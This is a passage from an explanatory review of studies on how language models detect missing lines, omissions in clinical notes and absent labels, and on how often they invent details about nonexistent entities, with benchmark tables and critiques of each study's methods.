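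An existence question names the label, so the model can search for it directly. In omission detection, nobody names the missing item, so the model needs a standard of comparison, such as an original document or a transcript, to work out what should be there. An existence question doesn't require one, because a dataset can have no angry posts without anything having been left out.

### Finding deleted lines

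Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, give a model a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and ask for a list of the missing lines. The documents are of three kinds:

- poems of 100 to 1,000 lines
- sequences of numbers, such as 117, 121, 125, in ascending, descending or random order
- GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to software, with some of the changed lines deleted

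The benchmark has 4,302 examples, with prompts averaging about 5,000 tokens. A simple program could solve every example in one pass through the two versions. The listed lines are scored by F1, so a model gains little by listing everything. Copying out a whole poem would recover every deleted line but give an F1 of only about 18%.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
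| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

The best average score among the 14 models was 71.2%. Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because a model can keep copying from the original when a long passage has been deleted, but has to stop and start when the missing lines are single and scattered. If so, a dataset with one deleted post would be particularly hard.

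To compare omissions with insertions, the researchers added lines from a Harry Potter dataset to poems and pull requests, and asked three models to find them. The models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the pull requests. Their scores on omissions were lower by an average of 56.9%, which the published scores suggest means percentage points. Part of this gap may come from the choice of insertions. A sentence about Hogwarts stands out in computer code, so a model could find it without comparing the two versions. Inserting lines from another poem by the same author would have been a fairer test.

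These scores are old, and there seem to be no results for 2026 models. The benchmark's leaderboard, on the page *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 models in June 2026. The newest result comes from *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks and tests the format by rerunning AbsenceBench. It tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, on 3,278 examples with two sets of prompts. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences with both sets, but only 23.4% or 44.7% on pull requests, depending on the prompts. The averages were 74.0% and 81.1%. These figures come from a second run, which split the work into smaller batches and checked that no answers were missing or out of order. The scores for all lines pooled together rose from 58.6% and 71.3% in the first run to 91.6% and 96.1% in the second.

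A model that readily reports omissions can report some that don't exist. Most of Claude's errors on the pull requests were of this kind. With the better prompts, it found 99.9% of the deleted lines, but it listed about 13 lines per example when fewer than four were missing.

### What the marker experiment supports

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism transformer language models use to draw on earlier text. Each token in the prompt has a *key*, which is a list of numbers. To produce the next token, the model compares its current state with all the keys and draws most on the tokens that match best. A deleted line leaves no tokens, so there is no key for the model to match.

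The researchers tested this idea by marking each gap, either with the words "missing line" in angle brackets or with a row of ten underscores. The average scores rose for all three models:

| Model | No marker | "Missing line" | Underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |

Across both markers, the average gain was 35.7% of the original score, or about 16 points. The attention explanation predicts this gain, but a gain would be likely even if the explanation were wrong. A marker shows how many lines are missing and where, so the model no longer has to detect the gap. It only has to find the neighbouring lines in the original and copy the text between them, which would also be easier for a person proofreading a long poem.

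The experiment is good evidence that locating the gaps is a large part of the difficulty, but weaker evidence about why. GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 52.1% when every gap had a label. Claude 4 Sonnet's near-perfect results on poems and sequences suggest that any limit from attention is not absolute. The deleted line also does have keys, because it is still in the original. A model could look for each line of the original in the copy, which would turn the task into a series of existence questions.

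### Model judges of clinical notes

AbsenceBench is easier than most practical cases because the copy should match the original line for line. But a summary is supposed to leave things out, so a checker has to decide which omissions matter.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in medicine, where AI "scribes" listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. A common way to check a draft is to give it to a second language model, called a *judge*, along with the transcript. Three earlier human audits found that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in such notes, so a judge that misses omissions misses most errors.

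The researchers first needed notes whose contents they could trust. They audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some of these notes may have been adequate for a clinic, since a concise note can legitimately omit details, but they could not serve as a reference for detecting omissions.

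Fox and colleagues built the answer key from the transcripts. They extracted the facts of each consultation, repaired the note to match, and made a second version with a single error. The benchmark has 500 pairs of notes. The flawed version lacks a fact in 298 pairs and contains something added or altered in the other 202. Deleting a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the checks.

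The main measure is *paired discrimination*, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counted as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.50. The researchers tested eight designs, which combine two criteria, two answer formats, and asking once or eight times. Their scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four of the eight show the pattern:

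| What the judge checks | Answer format | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

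The last two columns matter more in practice because a clinic has only one version of each note. Asking the yes/no judge about completeness as well as accuracy made it flag four times as many notes with omissions, but also nearly four times as many clean ones, so it didn't get much better at telling them apart. Asking eight times and combining the answers had little effect, presumably because a judge that misses an omission once will usually miss it again.

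Fox and colleagues also had a program rewrite the prompts and keep the versions that scored best. One rewrite scored 5.2 points higher than the original in paired discrimination on the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new notes. An explicit instruction to report omissions was the only wording change that helped. It raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% with the same 12.1% false-alarm rate, but paired discrimination was still only 0.556.

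Their explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to check. The judge can compare a wrong dose in a note with the transcript, but if the note leaves out an allergy, the omission doesn't make any sentence in it wrong. This explanation resembles the attention hypothesis but doesn't depend on it, since any reviewer who checks a note sentence by sentence would have the same problem.

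The main results come from one family of models, which answered without reasoning first. Two of the designs showed the same gap with a Gemini model, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. However, one of these designs caught about 20% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate below 4%, so the failure on single notes is not universal.

### Turning a gap into a list of names

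The fix is to replace the question "Is anything missing from this note?" with yes/no questions about whether specific facts are present. A model first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, without seeing the note. It then checks whether the note contains each one, for example by answering "Does this note record the clindamycin allergy?"

Fox and colleagues tested two versions. The first is a series of separate steps that list the facts, grade their importance, check each one, and flag the note if any critical fact is absent. The second is a single prompt that tells the model to list and check the facts itself, with plenty of room to reason. The automatic search had produced this prompt in an earlier experiment, where it performed poorly without room to reason.

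| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | not given |
| Separate steps | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 2.7% (3 of 112) | $0.45 |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% (108 of 293) | 6.2% (7 of 112) | $0.046 |

The separate steps cost about ten times as much, but each flag names the missing fact. Both methods still miss most of the omissions.

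A further experiment separates the effect of having a list from that of checking it item by item. An ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. It scored 0.634 when its prompt included a list of facts but it still gave one overall score. A version that gave a separate verdict on each fact scored 0.786. The list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. Allowing the ordinary judge to reason raised its score to 0.670 without a list, but only to 0.699 with one.

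Real notes were harder to judge. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the separate steps flagged 51.7% of those with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of those in which reviewers had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Real notes leave out many more facts than the repaired ones, so some of these false alarms are probably omissions that the reviewers did not count. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of those in which reviewers had found no error.

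In one group of failures, the two kinds of absence detection require different answers. In 57 pairs, Fox and colleagues removed a fact's main statement but left a full restatement elsewhere in the note. The separate steps flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four. If the fact is an allergy and someone asks whether the note mentions it, the correct answer is "yes". Failing to flag the note is a mistake only if the allergy should also appear in its proper section, as omission detection requires. The researchers make a reasonable case for this standard, because the surviving statement was usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look.

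### Existence questions already name the label

A researcher who asks whether a dataset contains the label "anger" has already named what to look for, while an ordinary judge of clinical notes has to work out for itself what might be missing. Low scores on detecting omissions therefore do not predict that a model will often say yes when a label is absent. This is an inference from how the tasks differ, since neither Fu and colleagues nor Fox and colleagues ask about absent labels in datasets.

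A habit that helps with one task can also hurt with the other. A model that reports only what it can point to in the text would wrongly say that nothing is missing from a note, because it can't point to text that isn't there. The same caution would give it a false-yes rate of zero when asked whether any of the nine remaining posts is angry, since it would find no anger and correctly answer "no". A model that reads "Oh great, rain again" as angry has a different problem, which no test of deleted lines would reveal.

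The repair also does not prove that models handle absent labels well. Each check in the repaired method is close to an existence question, and a model that calls a missing allergy "present" has given a false yes. But the detection rates do not isolate this error, because the method can also miss an omission when the first step leaves the fact out or grades it as unimportant.

An open request such as "Which categories are missing from this dataset?" names no label, so the model must first produce the candidates. If the prompt lists the eleven emotions, as it does in the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, the model can check them one by one. Without the list, it may omit an emotion such as trust, and a reader would not notice the omission from its answer.

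Even with the list, errors add up as they do across posts. If six of the eleven emotions are absent and the model has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging each of them present, it will name all six only about 53% of the time. A false yes is also harder to notice. If the model wrongly concludes that disgust is present, it leaves disgust out of its answer, whereas a direct question would have produced a "yes" that someone could check.

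The closest thing to a direct test of naming comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a different team from the one behind the counting tests. They showed models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one condition they named a word and asked whether it met the rule. In the other they asked for every word that did. These are the F1 scores:

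| Model | Judging a named word | Listing all the words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.599 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.769 | 0.483 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.932 | 0.673 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.961 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 0.999 | 0.964 |

Every model did better when the question named the word, although the prompt contained all the words in both versions. Reasoning removed most of the difference for the two strongest models, probably because it let them apply the rule to each word in turn. Reasoning may help less with emotions, which have no such simple rule.

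Chen and colleagues also asked models to correct lists of synonyms, some with two wrong words added and others with two correct words removed. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% of the added words but restored only 15% of the removed ones. The 72-billion-parameter version restored 37.5%, but it added more than five unsupported words on average when a list was already complete. In a similar test with simple rules and all candidate words in view, GPT-5.1 restored missing words in 63.6% of cases. It also added words to 54.4% of the lists that needed none, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

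The paper explains the asymmetry in terms similar to the certificates discussed at the start. A wrong word is already on the list, so a reviewer can expose it with one check. A missing word would also prove the list wrong, but the reviewer has to think of it first. Certifying that a list is complete, like certifying a "no", means ruling out every other candidate, unless the reviewer knows how many words there should be.

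Naming a label can draw a model's attention away from everything else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four models on 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding. The models mentioned the second finding almost every time when asked to report all clinically significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. Since the open request worked well when the finding was in the text, the difficulty with "what is missing?" seems to come from the absence itself rather than from the openness of the request.

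None of these studies tests the same absent labels with both a question that names them and an open question. Researchers could do this by taking samples that lack several emotions and giving a model three prompts: a yes/no question about each emotion, a request to choose the missing ones from a list, and a request to name the missing ones without a list. They would count how many absent emotions the model says are present under the first prompt and how many it leaves out under the other two. If the inference here is right, the third prompt should lead to by far the most omissions, even in models that rarely give a false yes.

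## How often models invent details about absent things

Besides wrongly saying that something exists, a model can invent details about it, such as the date of an angry post that nobody wrote. A model's *fabrication rate* is the share of questions about absent entities or fields that it answers with an invented detail. Researchers have published many such rates, but they are hard to compare because the tests differ in their questions, in what is absent and in what counts as invention.

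### Questions that the documents cannot answer

The most detailed figures come from *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026). Roig's method, RIKER, uses templates rather than a language model to turn a database of made-up facts into documents. Because the database defines what exists, no annotator has to work out what the documents leave out, which avoids most of the doubts about answer keys described earlier.

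Two kinds of question test whether a model invents details. One asks about an entity that appears in none of the documents, for example by asking for an unlisted employee's salary. The other asks about an optional field that a particular document lacks, such as the end date of a contract that has none. The correct response to both is that the information isn't there. Any specific answer about an absent entity must be invented, but a model asked about an absent field might instead copy a value from a neighbouring document. Roig's rates combine the two kinds of question.

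Roig tested 35 open-weight models with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000, running each setting eight times. The table shows some of the lowest fabrication rates that the models reached at any temperature and on any hardware:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
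| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 78.3% | 85.8% | not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, seven of the 35 models invented details in less than 10% of their answers, and the median was about 25%. Twenty models were above 25%, although Roig gives the number as 17 in the text. These rates come from each model's best setting, and choosing the lowest of several noisy results makes a model look slightly better than it is. The published percentages suggest about 1,000 answers per setting, so GLM 4.5's rate of 1.19% would be 12 inventions. In another setting at the same length, its rate was 1.88%, or about 19 inventions.

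None of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens stayed below 10%, though Qwen3 Next came close with 10.25%. However, Roig left out models that did not natively support that length, including five of the seven that were below 10% at 32,000 tokens, such as GLM 4.5. Some of those five might have stayed below 10%.

Models usually invented details more often when inputs were longer, but the increase was often small. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the best-case rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven, and the median change was an increase of about 4 percentage points. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens had a higher rate than at 32,000, with a median increase of about 10 points.

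The rate mostly grows more slowly than it would if errors were independent. If every stretch of text carried the same independent risk, a rate of 7% at 32,000 tokens would become about 25% at 128,000 and 37% at 200,000. Qwen3 Next stayed far below that curve. GLM 4.6 was below it at 128,000 tokens but far above it at 200,000, where it also answered only about 58% of the questions about present facts correctly. This suggests a general failure to read the documents accurately rather than an accumulation of small errors.

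### Finding facts and declining to invent them

Roig also asked questions whose answers do appear in a single document. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 89.95% of these correctly but invented answers to 53.04% of the questions about absent things. (The 49.5% in the table comes from a different temperature.) GLM 4.5 Air, a smaller relative of GLM 4.5, answered 91.07% of the first kind correctly and invented answers to 5.75% of the second. The two models would score almost the same on a test that asked only about facts in the document. If one in ten of a user's questions concerned something absent, Llama 3.1 70B would invent about five answers per 100 questions, and GLM 4.5 Air fewer than one.

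Finding facts that are present and declining to supply ones that are absent are separate but related abilities. Roig calls them "weakly correlated", which seems to understate the relationship. Across the 35 models, the published rates have a correlation of about −0.69, so models that find more facts generally invent less. But among the 21 models that found at least 88% of the present facts, fabrication still ranged from 1.88% to 53.04%.

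The same could be true of finding present labels in a dataset and ruling out absent ones.

Roig suspects that developers have to train resistance to invention separately, and argues that a model's family predicts this resistance better than its size does. Size is a poor predictor. In the Llama 3.1 family, the best-case rate of invention was 40% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 50% for the 70-billion one and 27% for the 405-billion one. But family isn't a very good predictor either, since the Qwen3 models range from 7% to 57%.

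### Temperature and the choice of models

Users often set the temperature to zero, hoping for more factual answers. Roig tested temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 across 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware. Zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 combinations, and one of the three higher temperatures did in the other 48, so Roig argues against using zero as a general rule. But if temperature made no difference, zero would give the lowest rate in only about a quarter of the combinations. It did so in 47%, which is mild evidence in its favour.

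Roig's better argument against temperature zero is that models get stuck repeating themselves more often. With 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B hit the output limit on 14% of its answers at temperature zero and 2% at temperature one. Temperature affects fabrication far less than the choice of model does. Llama 3.1 70B's fabrication rate fell by only 3.5 points at its best temperature.

The software that runs a model can matter more than the temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 invented 6.35% of answers on one hardware platform and 14.38% on another, both at temperature zero. Roig suspects that different software versions caused the gap, because the other models gave similar results on both platforms.

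Roig designed the test and works for Kamiwaza AI, but none of the 35 models is the company's own. A more important limitation is that the study includes only open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, so its rates cannot be applied to current models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The documents are also more regular than most real ones, and entity names are easier to check than emotions, so a model could do well on this test and still report anger in a calm dataset.

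### Made-up concepts

Another kind of test supplies no documents and asks about things that don't exist anywhere, like the invented Hong Kong bookshop mentioned earlier. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains more than 60,000 such concepts, made by recombining parts of real names, including "entermolecule chemistry", "Dock Hill miners' strike" and a supposed conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". Jung and Gonen kept only names that never appear in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text, so most are probably new, though a few may still exist somewhere.

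The researchers asked four basic types of question about each concept: whether it exists, what it means, and what date and place are associated with it. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply expressed doubt or treated the concept as real. Any reply that described the concept as real, without enough caveats, counted as a hallucination. Six open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters had these average rates:

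- 16.2% for questions about existence
- 33.4% for questions about meaning
- 22.0% for questions about dates
- 28.7% for questions about places

The averages hide large differences between models. The next table covers a subset of 1,060 invented medical, scientific and legal terms:

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
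| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 21% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 3% of the invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but explained 35% of them when asked what they meant. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 4% and 55%. These models can evidently recognise some invented terms, but often fail to do so when the question is worded as if the term were real.

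The pattern has exceptions. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated less often on questions about dates and places than on questions about existence. For invented events, places and creative works, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 29% for both existence and meaning. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about dates and places leave less room for a plausible answer than questions about meaning. This explanation fits Llama's results better than those of GPT-OSS-20B, which invented places more often than meanings.

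More training in a subject can lower or raise a model's hallucination rate. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, had an average hallucination rate of 47% on invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. SaulLM 7B, a legal model built on Mistral 7B, had a rate of 90% on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its base model.

A reply that expresses doubt can still contain invented details. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that had counted as abstentions and found false claims about related things in 11 of them. The published rates don't include these errors.

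The rates for the two Gemini models are among the few for closed models, but they measure how the models answer from memory. When documents are in the prompt, a model can look for the entity and find nothing, so a high rate from memory doesn't imply an equally high rate with documents. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots decline, probably because a search for an invented name finds no matches.

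### Asking which posts express anger

A question *presupposes* whatever it takes for granted. "When was the festival founded?" presupposes that there was a festival, and a model that answers with a year accepts this. The question "Does the festival exist?" allows either a yes or a no.

Questions about a dataset can differ in the same way. "Does the dataset contain anger?" allows a simple "no", but "Which posts express anger?" presupposes that at least one post does. If none of the ten posts from the opening example is angry, the correct reply is "none", which rejects that assumption. A model that accepts the assumption would probably pick the closest candidate, such as "Oh great, rain again".

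If the pattern in PhantomBench carries over to datasets, the second wording should produce more false reports of anger. A low false-yes rate on existence questions would then understate the errors in everyday use, because people often ask for the angry posts, or a summary of them, without first asking whether there are any. RIKER's questions about absent entities similarly presuppose that the entities are present, so its fabrication rates may be higher than the same models' false-yes rates would be on questions about whether the documents mention the entity.

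The effect may not be as strong with a dataset. The posts are in the prompt, and having to name one may make the model look for it.

Researchers could measure the effect by giving a model the same samples, none containing angry posts, and varying only the question. They could add a third wording, "Which posts, if any, express anger?", which removes most of the presupposition but still asks for evidence. Any post the model names would count as a false report. Researchers would also need samples with one angry post to count misses.

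### Models that affirm or deny almost everything

Earlier tests show why a low rate of false reports can be misleading. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tested four models from 2023 on American court cases, without supplying any documents. They asked whether each case was real and allowed only "yes" or "no". In a supplementary test, they repeated the question with invented cases such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong". These are the results for cases from the federal district courts, the lowest of the three levels they tested:

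| Model | Invented cases called real | Real cases called fake | Average accuracy on the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 0.1% | 52% |
| PaLM 2 | 71% | 2% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 17% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 24% | 88% |

GPT-3.5 said "yes" to nearly everything, whether the case was real or invented. It therefore had the highest accuracy of the four models on real cases, but its average accuracy across both kinds was close to chance.

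In Dahl and colleagues' results for the plain question of whether a case exists, GPT-4 and Llama 2 both accepted about three quarters or more of the real district court cases and rejected nearly all the invented ones. Both models could therefore tell the two kinds apart, although some of the invented names may have been easy to spot. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the two models have the opposite bias and simply prefer to deny that any case exists.

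Llama 2 called practically all of the 15,000 real cases fake when the prompt began with three worked examples. The researchers did not repeat the test of invented cases with that prompt, but a model that always answers "no" would have scored perfectly on that test, as it would on questions about absent labels.

The study also contains an early example of how presupposition affects answers. The researchers asked what a judge had argued in a dissenting opinion, using real cases and real judges who had not dissented in them. GPT-4 had accepted none of the invented Supreme Court cases, but it described a non-existent dissent for 69% of the Supreme Court questions, and PaLM 2 did so for 99%. Llama 2 did so for none, but often because it wrongly claimed that the case or the judge did not exist. The researchers counted these answers as successes because the model had not supplied a dissent.

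*ERBench* (Kim et al., 2024) tested more directly for a bias towards "yes" or "no" by asking the same thing in two opposite ways. One question is whether there is a 2009 film starring CCH Pounder and directed by James Cameron. The correct answer is "yes". The negated version asks whether it is true that there are no such films, and the correct answer is "no". Everything this test asks about exists, so a wrong answer shows which way a model leans rather than whether it invents things.

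On the film questions, GPT-3.5 answered 85% of the basic versions correctly but only 6% of the negated ones, because it said "yes" to most of both. Llama 2 answered 5% of the basic versions and 100% of the negated ones correctly, because it nearly always said "no", even though it named the correct film in 53% of its replies to the basic questions. GPT-4 was less biased toward either answer, and got 65% of the basic versions and 51% of the negated ones right.

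The same check would work for datasets. A researcher could ask "Does any post express anger?" and then, in a separate request, "Is it true that no post expresses anger?" If a model answers "yes" to both or "no" to both, its answers contradict each other, which the researcher can see without an answer key. On samples without anger, a bias towards "yes" would raise the error rate on the first question and lower it on the second, so the average of the two rates is a fairer measure than either alone.

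### Whether grading teaches models to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the influential argument that models invent details because developers reward it. In the first of the argument's two steps, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in the text, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, and a model that has seen one of these only once or never cannot reliably produce it. Some errors would therefore occur even if the text contained no mistakes.

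The second step is that later training doesn't remove these errors, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and admitting doubt earns none. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to produce models that always guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the grading and to tell the model the rule in advance. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. A model that is right with probability p then expects this score from answering:

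p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing helps only when the model's confidence is above 75%.

When a benchmark of existence questions accepts only "yes" or "no", an unsure model has to guess, and this alone doesn't make "yes" the better guess in general. With large random samples, however, "yes" is nearly always correct, so training on such questions could teach a model to say "yes" without reading. Balancing the questions between the two answers would remove this incentive, and adding a "cannot tell" option would allow credit for admitting doubt.

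The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Developers compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet the fabrication rates in RIKER range from 1% to 78%. Some developers may resist the incentive better than others, but the explanation doesn't cover how they do so. It also doesn't easily account for GLM 4.6, whose rate rose from 7% to 70% as the input grew, even though the model and its training stayed the same. The model may have become less certain about the contents of longer inputs and guessed more, but it may also have confidently confused one entity with another.

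*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for some errors, in which the model has the relevant knowledge but a stronger association overrides it. In one example, the model has to choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein fits a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The correct answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because his name is so closely linked with relativity.

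One study tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, without web search, on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact separately, so it didn't lack the knowledge. A second set of 500 questions was about everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Gemini got 3.6% of these wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The questions were designed as traps, so error rates would probably be lower on ordinary ones.

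Hu and colleagues also give a mathematical account, but it adds little support because its conclusion, that a model can choose the more familiar of two candidates, follows almost directly from the assumption that the prompt does not change their relative plausibility. The experiments are better evidence. They also fit findings on photos, where the absent objects that models most often report are ones that usually appear alongside the objects present. A model that reports disgust in a sample full of angry posts could be making the same mistake, and a penalty for guessing might not prevent it, because the model's confidence in its answer may be high.

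The main weakness of the proposed remedy is that it works only if models are less confident when they are likely to be wrong. Dahl and colleagues tested this by asking each legal question ten more times at a higher temperature and treating the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. All four models were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 gave the fewest wrong answers, but a penalty based on confidence would probably have stopped PaLM 2's wrong guesses more reliably than GPT-4's.
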